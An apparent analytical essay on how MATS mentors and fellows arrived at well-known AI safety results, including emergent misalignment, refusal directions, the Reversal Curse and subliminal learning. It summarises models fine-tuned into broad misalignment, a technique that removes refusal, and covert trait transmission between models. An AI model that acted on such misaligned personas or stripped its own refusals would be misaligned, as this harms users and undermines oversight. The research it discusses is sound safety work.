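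But Tan does not appear in Betley's account of the discovery. Betley turned to the insecure-code experiment no earlier than November 2024, and *Tell Me About Yourself*, published in January 2025, already included the low alignment ratings. Betley worked at Truthful AI by then, and Sztyber-Betley was an academic collaborator. So emergent misalignment seems to have started as staff research and become a MATS paper because a fellow helped develop it.

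This makes the discovery a poor example of a fellow's initiative producing a breakout result. It isn't a clear example of a mentor's initiative either, because the two people who noticed and first checked the anomaly were neither the fellow nor the mentor. Tan's judgement could still have shaped what followed. Tan recalls being praised by several people for their research taste, and Tan's *Writing* page lists a March 2025 post called *Open problems in emergent misalignment*.

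### What Evans contributed

Warsaw University of Technology's *Anna Sztyber-Betley PhD contributes as co-author to two publications in Nature* describes Betley as the team's leader and Evans as the research director. The best evidence for Evans's influence is the research programme Betley was working on. Before the insecure-code experiment succeeded, the group had fine-tuned models on examples of risky decisions, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The data never contained words like "risk", yet a fine-tuned model described its own approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

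Those earlier results gave the team a reason to take the low alignment rating seriously. In a post on X, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley explains that models had so far described their learned behaviour fairly accurately and this one was describing itself as misaligned, so it seemed worth checking whether it was.

Some made-up numbers show how much this background could matter. Suppose a researcher thinks the odds that insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned are 1 to 99. If models' self-ratings are noise, a low rating leaves those odds unchanged. If earlier experiments suggest that a misaligned model is ten times as likely as an aligned one to give such a rating, the odds rise to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%, which is high enough to justify asking the model a few more questions. Someone from a group with no experience of self-ratings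 could have seen the same 40 out of 100 and ignored it.

The programme may also have prompted Betley's question. According to Quanta Magazine, the team set out to learn whether a model knows when it is aligned, but Betley gives the impression that the question was unplanned. His account is more reliable, since he asked the question himself and has nothing to gain by saying so. Even an unplanned question could have come from the programme, because people who regularly ask models to describe themselves are more likely than others to ask one about its values.

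Evans also assembled the team. He expects to hire some Astra fellows full-time, which is how Betley went from fellow to staff researcher. If Betley's persistence and curiosity were what mattered, Evans deserves credit for recruiting him. But that credit is for good judgement in selecting people, and Betley might have been just as persistent in another group.

It is less clear who decided to pursue the anomaly. Evans told Quanta Magazine that "we thought, maybe it really is misaligned, and we should explore this". In Betley's account, the first check was Sztyber-Betley's idea, and it took only a few questions. Turning one strange answer into a paper took far more work. When the team fine-tuned models on secure code instead, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security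 class. The effect of the insecure code therefore depended on the context in which the model supplied it. Fine-tuning on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, produced misalignment without any code.

These comparisons turned a curious observation into a scientific result, and choosing them well takes taste in Nanda's broad sense. In a mid-2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans explains the comparisons in detail but says "we" throughout. A director would normally help choose such experiments and would almost certainly have to approve the time spent on them, but that doesn't mean Evans thought of them.

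### The follow-up by Turner and Soligo

The original paper left open why narrow training has such broad effects. In June 2025, Ed Turner and Anna Soligo, two MATS fellows in Nanda's stream, and their colleagues published *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up that made the question much easier to study. They wanted to look inside misaligned models, but the best open model from the original paper, which has 32 billion parameters (adjustable internal values), gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time. Another 33% of its answers were incoherent, so it was hard to separate misalignment from general damage.

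Turner and Soligo replaced the insecure code with three sets of harmful advice, about medicine, extreme sports and finance. Models trained on these gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and coherence rose from 67% to 99%. The effect appeared in all nine models they tested, which came from three families and included one with 0.5 billion parameters. The researchers also produced it with a very small change to a single layer of a 14-billion-parameter model.

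A commenter on the post objected that the new test was easier, because the original models had to generalise from code to advice in plain English, whereas the new ones only went from one kind of advice to another. The authors replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending murder is still a large leap. The objection weakens the comparison between 6% and 40%, but has little bearing on the gain in coherence, which made the models useful for further research.

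Nobody involved has publicly said who chose the problem. The post credits Soligo with making two of the datasets and comparing the models, Turner with the experiments behind the single-layer result, and Mia Taylor with the medical dataset. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan "provided guidance and feedback". That suggests the fellows did most of the work, but a mentor who proposed the project in its first week could have received the same credit. The motive given in the post suggests that the fellows made at least part of the choice, because the need for cleaner models came from difficulties in experiments that Turner and Soligo were running.

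The broader question was already public. Tan had posted a list of open problems three months earlier, and Turner and Soligo thank Tan for conversations and feedback. OpenAI researchers also published an investigation of emergent misalignment in June. Betley and colleagues could list four follow-up papers and two blog posts by the time of their conference talk. When several groups take up a question within months, choosing it is weak evidence of anyone's taste. Turner and Soligo stood out more for seeing that they first needed better models to study.

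Nanda's influence is easier to see in the methods. The refusal paper by Arditi and colleagues, also from Nanda's stream, had traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe a similar test for misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They subtracted a model's average internal activity on aligned answers from its activity on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model largely restored normal behaviour. The same direction also worked on models trained on different kinds of harmful data. A fellow could have learned the technique from the published paper, but fellows in Nanda's stream could also ask people who had used it.

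Soligo and colleagues then took up the harder question of why a model doesn't simply learn to give bad medical advice and stay normal otherwise. They found that it can, but only if they penalised changes to its behaviour on other topics. Mixing in good advice on those topics was not enough. Broad misalignment also fitted the training data with a smaller change to the model than narrow misalignment did, and was more robust when they disturbed that change. The fellows and their mentors were deliberately following up a known anomaly, whereas Betley had stumbled on one while asking about something else.

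### Noticing an anomaly and choosing a question

Nobody had chosen emergent misalignment as a problem, so discovering it didn't show much taste if taste means choosing good problems, as Olah defines it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans says he knows of no theory that predicted the result, and the researchers the team surveyed before publication didn't expect it either. Evans can take credit for a productive research programme on self-knowledge, but the paper that answered the programme's own question has far fewer citations than the emergent misalignment paper, which grew out of a side experiment.

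The discovery is a good example of taste in Nanda's broader sense, which includes telling an interesting anomaly from noise. Betley and Sztyber-Betley most clearly exercised that taste. Evans probably contributed less directly, through a programme that made the anomaly meaningful and a group with time to investigate it. This could be a real mentor effect even if he made none of the decisions on the evening of the discovery.

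The mentor's research taste could also be compatible with all the luck that Betley describes. Suppose that a discovery needs seven things to go right, each with a probability of 70%. The chance that all seven do is about 8%, so whoever succeeds will rightly feel lucky. But a group that runs ten such projects has a 57% chance of at least one discovery. If a less perceptive mentor's projects each had a 4% chance, ten of them would have a 34% chance of producing at least one. The better mentor would produce more discoveries over time, even though each would still look like an accident to the person who made it.

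We would therefore want to know how often the same group has such accidents. According to Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find*, subliminal learning was also first noticed by accident, while researchers were studying emergent misalignment. Sztyber-Betley describes a third case in her interview with Science in Poland. The team trained a model on bird names from a nineteenth-century book without realising that the names were outdated. They then noticed it behaving as if it were living in the past, naming the telegraph as a recent invention.

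Three useful accidents are better evidence of a knack for noticing anomalies than one, although the group learned from the first what to look for. People rarely report odd results that led nowhere, so we don't know how many the group pursued without success. Since Evans and Sztyber-Betley were both involved in all three, the pattern could be explained by a perceptive colleague as well as by a perceptive mentor.

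## Who supplied the question in five other projects

Few fellowship papers come with an account as detailed as Betley's. For five other well-known results, the evidence is mostly a paragraph on who did what, some acknowledgements, a forum post or an interview. We can still ask the same questions about each project: who posed the research question, whether it extended the mentor's earlier work, who ran the first decisive experiment, what the team dropped or redirected and on whose advice, and what the fellow had done before.

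### Questions that began with a mentor

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest case of a fellow working on a mentor's question. The team trained small extra networks to split a language model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as apostrophes. On an automated test, these features were easier to interpret than single neurons or the directions found by standard statistical methods, especially in the model's early layers.

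The problem they were addressing was already known. Models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had proposed sparse autoencoders as a remedy in an interim report on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research. Cunningham and colleagues write that this report motivated their work, and they built on its method. Their network turns a vector of activity **x** into a list of feature strengths **c**, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Training minimises

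‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁,

where **x̂** is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises using many features at once, and α sets the balance. They credit the interim report with showing by experiment that this kind of penalty can recover the true features behind a set of data.

They then had to show that the features of a real language model mean something to people, and used a scoring method from OpenAI to do it. One language model describes a feature from examples of text that activate it, and another predicts the feature's activity from that description. The score measures how closely the predictions match the real activity. The paper's reference list gives access dates of 10 May 2023 for Sharkey's report and 14 May for OpenAI's method, so the team probably knew about both around four months before the paper came out. Cunningham and colleagues don't say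 who thought of combining them, though this may have been one of the most important decisions in the project.

The fellows' own replication of the interim report doesn't change this conclusion, because the question and the core of the method came from the report. The new team produced the evidence that made the method convincing, including causal tests in which changing a few features altered how the model completed a sentence. Sharkey was a co-author, though, and could have suggested any of these tests.

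Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs contributed equally to the paper, so it was also not the work of one fellow. Only Cunningham lists MATS as an affiliation. All three list EleutherAI, an open research collective that also had computing resources for the project. The paper gives no other information about what Cunningham had done before.

The team seems to have changed direction once. They tried the method on MLP layers, which do much of a model's computation, but many of the features it learned there never became active. They concentrated instead on the residual stream, which carries information between layers. They don't mention anyone's advice, and may not have needed any. A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so they could find out quickly what worked.

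The refusal paper has a more complicated history because it involved two mentors. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction mediates refusal in a range of chat models, and that they could erase it while leaving most of the models' other abilities intact.

Nanda is the senior author, but the idea of looking for such a direction came from Nina Panickssery, who mentored Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso in an earlier programme, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). The question followed directly from Panickssery's earlier work. In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues had found a direction that changed how often a model refused in multiple-choice tests, but it did not work when the model wrote longer answers.

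Obeso ran the initial experiments on changing refusal by adding a direction. Arditi made the central finding, that removing one direction is enough to stop a model refusing. Arditi continued the project at MATS under Nanda, with another fellow, Aaquib Syed. Arditi and colleagues don't say whether the central finding came before or after the project moved to MATS. If Nanda was already supervising the project, his feedback may have contributed to the discovery. Otherwise, he recognised a promising project and helped to finish it.

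The project's aim also changed, from explaining how one model, Llama-2 7B Chat, refuses requests to making a simple claim about many models. That broader claim was probably much of the paper's appeal, but nobody gets credit for the change. The contribution statement says that Daniel Paleka suggested more thorough evaluations and that Wes Gurnee advised on the experiments and on how to frame the paper. Neither was the project's mentor, so even here several people's judgement shaped the paper.

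The claim has turned out to be a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that they correspond to different directions, although steering a model along any of them had broadly similar effects. The original question still led to useful work, which is much of what people mean by choosing a good problem.

Nanda supplied the question for an earlier MATS paper, *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). The paper studied small networks trained on operations from group theory, such as combining two reorderings of five objects. The networks seemed to learn the same general algorithm but with different details. For example, four networks trained on addition modulo 113 each relied on three or four main frequencies, and only one frequency appeared in more than one network.

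In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda describes how the project began. Nanda had already worked out that a small network does modular addition by treating numbers as rotations around a circle. But this did not explain how networks learn to combine reorderings, a puzzle Nanda mentioned at a party. Two guests, Sam Box and Joe Benton, suspected that the answer involved representation theory, which describes groups in terms of rotations and similar transformations. Box later sent Nanda a first draft of the algorithm. Bilal Chughtai, a MATS fellow, developed the idea into a study of many groups.

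Nanda posed the question, people outside the fellowship supplied the key idea, and the fellow set much of the project's scope. By the time of the interview, other researchers had argued that the proposed algorithm was wrong, and Nanda had not yet read their rebuttal. Even if the algorithm is wrong, Nanda may still have been right that the puzzle was worth solving.

### Questions that began with an anomaly

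Nobody set out to find the Reversal Curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT-3 model on invented facts and then asked it for people's names. It was right 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description before the name, and never when they had put the name first. GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

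According to the paper's contribution statement, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland discovered the effect while working on the group's previous paper, *Taken out of context*. They also designed and ran the first version of what became the paper's third experiment. In it, the researchers gave models instructions for answering certain questions, with either the question or the answer first. In the final version, every model scored above 80% when the order matched the test and below 7% when it didn't. Lukas Berglund designed the first two experiments, including the one with invented facts. So the paper's last experiment was probably the first to be run.

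The statement credits Evans with managing the project, helping to write the paper and helping to check whether publishing it could cause harm, but not with the discovery. The project still grew out of his research programme, since all seven authors had worked on *Taken out of context*. The fellows therefore had relevant experience, and the team had a method to reuse. *Taken out of context* had found that rephrasing a fact in several ways helped models to apply it, so the team tried that again. They also tried other model families and sizes, and added examples of facts stated in both orders, but none of this fixed the problem.

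Berglund and colleagues don't explain how they decided that a failure in one project deserved its own paper, though Evans, as manager, would normally have had a say. That decision may have mattered as much as noticing the effect, because many researchers would have rewritten their training data and moved on.

In the contribution statement, the only experiment credited specifically to Meg Tong, the second author, is an unpublished variation on one of Berglund's. Tomasz Korbak's specific contributions were help with figures and feedback on the writing and code. Their names on both this paper and the sycophancy paper are therefore weaker evidence of a fellow effect than they first appear.

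Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published the same finding a few days later, after training models from scratch, and Roger Grosse and colleagues found further evidence with a different method at around the same time. Allen-Zhu then worked on a remedy. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that also training a model on reversed text makes it much better at questions that reverse the order of a fact it has learned. Without Evans's group, the field would probably have learned of the problem within weeks.

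Sztyber-Betley says subliminal learning also began with an accident, during the work on emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues found that a "student" model picks up its "teacher" model's trait even after they filter every explicit reference to it out of the training data, but only if both models start from the same base model or a very similar one.

It isn't clear who noticed the effect. Besides Evans, three of the paper's authors worked at his organisation or regularly collaborated with it. One of them could have noticed the effect and told the two fellows, Cloud and Le, or a fellow could have found it while repeating the group's experiments. The authors also don't say in their public summary who ran the first decisive experiment.

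They did not deduce the effect from theory. The paper includes a theorem that if a student starts out identical to its teacher, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, will not move the student further from the teacher. But in the forum discussion, one of the authors concedes that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict the results.

According to *Inside the Viral Subliminal Learning AI Paper with author Minh Le*, the summary of a podcast interview, the team first planned to use a love of eagles but switched to owls because owls have fewer associations that could confuse the results. In the forum discussion, an author adds that the team failed to transmit "wealth seeking behavior". Neither source mentions a mentor's advice. Before the fellowship, Le was an independent researcher, and Cloud had written *Gradient Routing* in Turner's MATS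 stream.

The paper has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. The 2026 paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the models on which Cloud and Le found the effect most reliably.

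### A paper with no recorded origin

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy, and that models tended to rate their own summaries more highly. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in proportion.

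Nobody has said publicly who posed the question behind *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. In a forum post with the same title, the team credits the NYU Alignment Research Group for mentorship but doesn't name a person. Arjun Panickssery, the fellow, is the first author and lists only MATS as an affiliation. Shi Feng is the corresponding author, but perhaps only because Feng's email address would still work after the fellowship.

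Much of the groundwork was public. Several teams had reported that models favour their own output. In August 2023, entrants in an Apart Research sprint had tested whether models recognise their own writing. GPT-4 had done worse than chance. The new step was to ask whether models prefer their own writing *because* they recognise it. Choosing that question took good taste in Olah's sense, but the taste could have been Panickssery's, Feng's or Bowman's. The paper cites no earlier work led by Feng or Bowman, which is weak evidence that the question did not simply continue a mentor's research.

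We know equally little about who designed the experiments. One of them trained models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, to check whether training in general explained the result. The forum post includes Claude 2 among the models that wrote summaries, but the paper does not. The team apparently changed the models between versions, but gives no reason.

### Which pattern is most common

The table sets out the answers for all six projects. "Not stated" means that these sources don't answer the question.

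| Project | Source of the question | Link to the mentor's earlier work | First decisive experiment | Known changes | Fellow's earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Sharkey's interim report | Direct | Not stated; three joint first authors | Focus on the residual stream | Not stated, beyond EleutherAI |
| Refusal direction | Nina Panickssery, Arditi's mentor before Nanda | Direct for Panickssery | Arditi, after initial work by Obeso | From one model to many | SPAR project on refusal |
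| Reversal Curse | Anomaly that Balesni and Stickland noticed | Grew out of the group's previous paper | Probably Balesni and Stickland | One experiment left unpublished | *Taken out of context* |
| Subliminal learning | Anomaly; finder not stated | Grew out of emergent misalignment | Not stated | Eagles replaced by owls | Cloud: *Gradient Routing*; Le: independent research |
| LLM evaluators | Not stated | No clear link | Not stated | Different set of models | Not stated |
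| *A Toy Model of Universality* | Nanda | Direct | Not stated; Box drafted the algorithm | From one group to many | Not stated |

Of the five main projects, two began with a mentor's question, two began with an accident, and one has no recorded origin. Including Nanda's party puzzle would add a third mentor's question, and including emergent misalignment would add a third accident, so the two origins would still be tied.

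None of the five projects is a documented case of a fellow thinking of a question that a mentor then refined. The refusal paper comes closest, because Arditi came to Nanda at MATS with the project already under way. Another mentor had suggested the question, but this is clear only from the project's link to SPAR. Judging from MATS alone, a reader would credit Arditi with bringing it.

Four projects are too few to show that fellows rarely supply the questions. If a third of breakout projects began with a fellow's own question, four chosen at random would include none of these about 20% of the time, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20. If half did, this would happen about 6% of the time. And the fifth project may have been Panickssery's idea.

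In all four documented cases, a more senior researcher had already started the line of work. Sharkey had proposed the method, Nina Panickssery had found a limited version of the refusal direction, and Evans's group had built the experiments in which both anomalies appeared. The junior researchers often made the crucial finding, but someone else had chosen the research direction. This supports a mentor effect, although the mentor responsible was not always the senior author.

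It is harder to say how much that choice mattered to the field. Other researchers independently discovered the Reversal Curse within days. Sparse autoencoders also had more than one source. Arditi and colleagues cite both Cunningham's paper and a 2023 paper by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic as recent work using the method, and an earlier team had applied a related technique to language models in 2021. When several groups reach a result at about the same time, a mentor's taste may determine who publishes it first but not whether anyone finds it.

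### How far to trust contribution statements

Contribution statements are short, and all the authors have to accept them. The refusal paper's statement covers seven people in fewer than 200 words. It credits Nanda with "guidance and feedback throughout", although the project began under another mentor, according to the acknowledgements. Turner and Soligo's post credits Nanda in almost the same words, which are too vague to be useful for comparing mentors.

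The Reversal Curse paper uses the same sentence about discovering the effect for both Balesni and Stickland, which looks like agreed wording. They may have noticed the effect together, or one may have seen the odd result and the other understood it. Readers can't tell which, and the authors may have preferred not to decide.

The bias could favour either mentors or fellows. An established mentor has little need for more credit and may give it away to help a fellow find a job. A fellow who needs a reference may hesitate to dispute a mentor's version. The most trustworthy entries are specific and credit someone with less power over the paper. We therefore have good reason to believe the credits in a paper that lists Nanda last and attributes the original idea to Nina Panickssery, or in a paper from Evans's group that names two other people as the discoverers.

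Interviews add detail, but people remember events as good stories. In the Inside View interview, Nanda gives the example of grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. Researchers supposedly discovered it because they left a model training over a weekend. Nanda doesn't know whether this is true, but hopes so because "it's a great story". Nanda's memory of the party is first-hand, so it is better evidence, but it could still leave out conversations that led nowhere.

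The largest gap in the sources is failed projects. The sources describe only a few failures, all within the six successful projects: Tong's unpublished experiment, the inactive features in MLP layers and the failed attempt to transmit wealth-seeking. None describes a fellowship project that a team abandoned altogether, let alone one that a mentor told a fellow to stop. We therefore can't tell how often mentors' questions failed to produce results, or whether a mentor's decision to stop a project was right.

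This matters even if every published history is accurate. Let *h* be the share of breakout results that began with a mentor's question, and *q* the share of all fellowship projects that did. A project that starts from a mentor's question is then

[*h* / (1 − *h*)] ÷ [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

times as likely to become a breakout result as any other project. The four documented cases give *h* = 0.5, for what so small a sample is worth. If mentors supply the question for 20% of all projects, their questions are four times as likely to succeed. If they supply it for 80%, which is plausible in programmes where mentors pitch the projects, their questions are only a quarter as likely to succeed.

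The same histories could therefore support opposite conclusions about mentors' taste, depending on what share of all fellowship projects mentors proposed. Nobody has published that number, but fellowships could easily collect it by recording who proposed each project in its first weeks, before anyone knows which projects will succeed.

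## What mentors say they do and what fellows say helped

Contribution statements rarely describe the weekly meetings where much of the supervision happens. Several well-known mentors have explained how they work, and MATS has surveyed fellows about what helped them. These accounts also give a rough idea of how often mentors supply the research question. MATS reports that in Winter 2023–24, mentors most commonly "shaped" their fellows' choice of project, while some assigned a topic or offered a list of options.

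### How mentors describe their methods

Neel Nanda gives the most explicit account of what he does as a mentor. He tells applicants that his main role is to "lend you my research taste" while they develop their own. He helps with the open-ended decisions he considers part of taste, suggests other explanations for fellows' results, and points out papers they have missed. Some fellows value him as a light-touch manager who keeps them accountable.

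Most of this happens in one meeting a week. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he takes on about eight fellows every six months and sees them in pairs, with all four meetings in roughly one evening. He often doesn't read the fellows' code and hopes it isn't full of bugs.

Nanda also gives applicants a long list of problems he would like someone to work on. Such a list lets a mentor influence a project before the first meeting. Since mid-2024, Nanda has become more pessimistic about ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, according to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's page for his Winter 2027 stream. He now looks for problems that stand in the way of safe advanced AI and that researchers can study on today's models, even if the best method is as simple as editing a model's written reasoning.

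Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, relies less on judging ideas in advance. In the interview *How I Select Alignment Research Projects*, he tells Henry Sleight that he doesn't think he has "particularly strong or great alignment intuitions". He takes a topic that other researchers consider important, such as models' awareness of their own situation, and looks for an experiment he can make progress on. He thinks many areas of alignment research lack experimental results more than they lack theories.

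In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Perez collects advice he has given collaborators and lists the qualities strong collaborators tend to have, weighted by importance. He limits the list to highly experimental work on language models, excluding interpretability, and accepts that researchers can succeed in other ways.

A commenter on the interview objected that Perez's approach would reliably produce papers, but mostly ones somebody else would soon have written. Perez replied that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. Citation counts can't settle this disagreement, because a paper published a month before similar papers may still get most of the citations.

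Perez also helped change how MATS supports its mentors. In autumn 2023, a MATS research manager began holding weekly check-ins with each of his fellows and sending him written reports on their progress and problems. This let him see what was going wrong across the whole stream without using his own meetings to find out. MATS offered the same service to other mentors that winter. A mentor who organises a stream this well could get more out of it without having better research taste than other mentors.

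Owain Evans says more in interviews about the logic of his experiments than about supervision. He told Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) that the training data in the emergent misalignment work contained a narrow kind of bad behaviour, so his team next asked what would happen if the data contained none. They trained a model on 90 harmless facts, such as a favourite soup or composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model began to identify as Hitler and express his political views, although the team had kept politics out of the data. They found a similar effect with US presidents.

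Fellows can learn and reuse the method of removing one ingredient from a surprising result. But Evans was explaining experiments that had already worked, and a line of research usually looks more logical in hindsight.

Evans and Perez give some of the same practical advice. In January 2025 they published *Tips On Empirical Research Slides* with James Chua and John Hughes, and LessWrong's *Research Taste* page lists the post. Chua had worked with both mentors, so fellows have probably also carried some of their methods from one stream to another.

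Some mentors now supervise jointly. In MATS's shared "megastream", fellows in Summer 2026 met their mentors every week, and some teams also met daily on their own. Each project had a primary mentor, who was the main decision-maker at key milestones, and co-mentors, who gave feedback. Having a primary mentor makes it clearer who had the final say, but the co-mentors' feedback makes it harder to credit the result to one person's taste.

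None of these methods is unusual enough to explain why only some streams have breakout results. In Winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported two hours a week of communication with their mentor, so Nanda's hour and a half per pair is, if anything, low. Mentors whose fellows produced little may have held the same meetings and given the same advice, but they have less reason to publish it, and fewer people would read it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his success was "mostly luck", because he joined a tiny field just before it grew.

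### Why a few hours a week may be enough

Nanda argues that research taste takes very little time to use, though it may be slow to learn. Coding fills most of a fellow's week, and he doesn't have time to do it for them. But someone who already has good judgement about research can apply it in a short conversation, which Nanda calls "very cheap on my time".

Over 12 weeks, two fellows working 40 hours a week put in 960 hours, while Nanda spends 18 hours in meetings with them. Suppose the pair has to make four important choices, and each wrong choice sets them back two weeks. If they choose correctly half the time, they lose four weeks on average. If Nanda's advice raises that to 70%, they lose 2.4 weeks. In that case, his 18 hours of meetings would save 1.6 weeks, or 128 hours of the fellows' work.

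With different made-up numbers, ignoring the mentor could be the better choice. If the advice led the pair to choose correctly only 40% of the time, they would lose 4.8 weeks, 64 working hours more than if they had decided for themselves. Small differences in judgement can matter a lot in either direction, and Nanda's explanation assumes that the mentor is right more often than the fellow.

Mentoring could improve a mentor's taste by exposing them to more projects. *Research Taste Exercises* recommends paying attention when other people try ideas you have had, since researchers may have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. A mentor with four pairs every six months sees about eight projects a year, far more than most people could complete alone. If so, famous mentors would have a growing advantage, because their reputation brings them more fellows and so more projects to learn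 from.

Mentors can also save fellows time by knowing how projects usually go. Nanda says junior researchers often get stuck because they think they should already have a hypothesis, when they are still exploring and don't yet know the right questions. He advises them to check every day or two whether they have learned anything and, if they haven't, to try a different tool. A mentor can recognise this problem without special insight into the topic.

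In *My Research Process*, a later post in the same series, Nanda says that talent matters but that people largely learn taste. He compares a mentor's answers to the labelled examples used to train a model, so a fellow can practise by guessing what the mentor will say.

If fellows learn taste this way, comparisons of fellows who changed mentors are harder to interpret. A fellow might learn good taste from one mentor and then write an influential paper with another. We would credit the fellow or the second mentor, even though the first mentor contributed to the success.

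### Finding out early that an idea will fail

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt advises in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018) that researchers start a project with whatever work will reveal the most per hour about whether it can succeed. People often start with the easy parts, then find an obstacle in a hard part that makes the earlier work useless.

Suppose a project has two steps, both of which must work. Step A takes five weeks and has a 10% chance of failure. Step B takes one week and has a 60% chance of failure. The researcher can do them in either order, learns whether a step has worked only at the end of it, and gives up if it hasn't. The expected time is

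A first: 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 weeks

B first: 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.0 weeks.

The chance that both steps work is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, in either order. But with B first, most failures come after only a week. A researcher who kept trying projects like this one would need about 16 weeks per success with A first (5.9 ÷ 0.36) and about eight with B first.

For projects with many steps, comparing every possible order takes too long. Steinhardt's shortcut is to calculate a failure rate for each step,

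λ = ln(1/*p*) / *T*,

where *p* is the step's chance of success and *T* is the time it takes, and to start with the highest. Step A has a rate of about 0.02 per week and step B about 0.92, so B should clearly come first.

The shortcut assumes that a task can fail at any point, which matters when the choice is close. In Steinhardt's example, one task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and another takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If failures appear only at the end, the short task should come first, because that order saves 24 minutes on average, while the reverse saves 18. If failures can appear at any time, it is slightly better to start with the long task.

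Both methods require researchers to know which steps are likely to fail, and newcomers often don't. A fellow who thinks step B has only a 1% chance of failure would do step A first under either method. A mentor who knows that B usually fails can correct this in one sentence and save the fellow 2.9 weeks on average. This is probably the simplest way for a mentor's judgement to make a large difference in a short meeting.

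Steinhardt also recommends doing quick checks on every part of a project before carrying any of them out. Before spending weeks preparing a dataset, for example, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. The researcher can also temporarily replace a difficult component with an idealized version, such as one that has access to the test answers. If the whole system still performs badly, building the real component probably won't help.

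Researchers save even more time if they can rule out a whole approach. If a project has three steps and ten ways to do each, there are 1,000 combinations. One failed attempt rules out a single combination, but showing that one way of doing the first step can never work rules out 100. Steinhardt recalls spending months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, although he had the data to identify that reason within a couple of weeks. A mentor who was less absorbed in the details might have noticed it sooner.

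He also warns against dropping ideas just because they seem unpromising or a few attempts have failed. When he feels pessimistic about an approach, he tries to show that it can't work, and if he can't, he often becomes more optimistic. By this standard, a mentor who doubts an idea should suggest a decisive test before telling the fellow to stop.

Steinhardt says he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach and then completed a project every four months on average. But he also made other changes, and he is only one researcher. The arithmetic is better evidence than his experience that stopping early can help, though neither shows how well mentors choose what to stop.

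### Trying more ideas

Fellows who abandon weak ideas quickly have time to try others. Suppose each idea has a 5% chance of leading to a breakout result. A fellow who tries one has a 5% chance of success, while a fellow who tries six independent ideas has a chance of

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

If a fellow can tell within two weeks whether an idea is promising, they can try six ideas in a 12-week programme and use the extension to develop any that work.

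In this example, speed matters more than a large improvement in taste. If a mentor's ideas were twice as good but the fellow had time to try only one, the chance of success would be 10%, compared with 47% if the fellow could try more of them. Perez's account fits the fast approach, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people who iterate quickly have strikingly different success rates from those who don't. So some of what looks like a mentor's good taste may be a habit of testing ideas quickly, which a mentor can teach without being especially good at predicting which ideas will work.

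Quick tests will sometimes reject good ideas. If they rejected half, each attempt would have a 2.5% chance of success, and six attempts would have a 14% chance of at least one success. Six quick attempts would be more likely to succeed than one thorough attempt unless the tests rejected about 83% or more of the good ideas. So mentors can be wrong quite often about what to drop and still improve fellows' chances, as long as fellows go on to try something else.

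However, the six ideas probably aren't fully independent, especially if they come from the same mentor's agenda. Suppose the agenda has a 25% chance of being sound. If it is, each idea has a 20% chance of success, and if it isn't, none can succeed. Each idea still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the six succeeds falls from 26% to 18%. Fellows also tend to try their best idea first, so the sixth will usually be worse than the first.

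Some evidence from another field suggests that trying things partly to learn about them pays off. *Exploit or Explore?* examines how large structural biology labs divided their resources among more than 300,000 projects, each an attempt to find a molecule's three-dimensional structure. In simulations where the labs did no such exploring, their output and citations fell substantially. Those projects were much more alike than AI safety projects, and each had a clear test of success, so the labs could learn more from one attempt about the next. A fellow who drops an unpromising idea may learn little about whether the next one will work.

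### What fellows say helped

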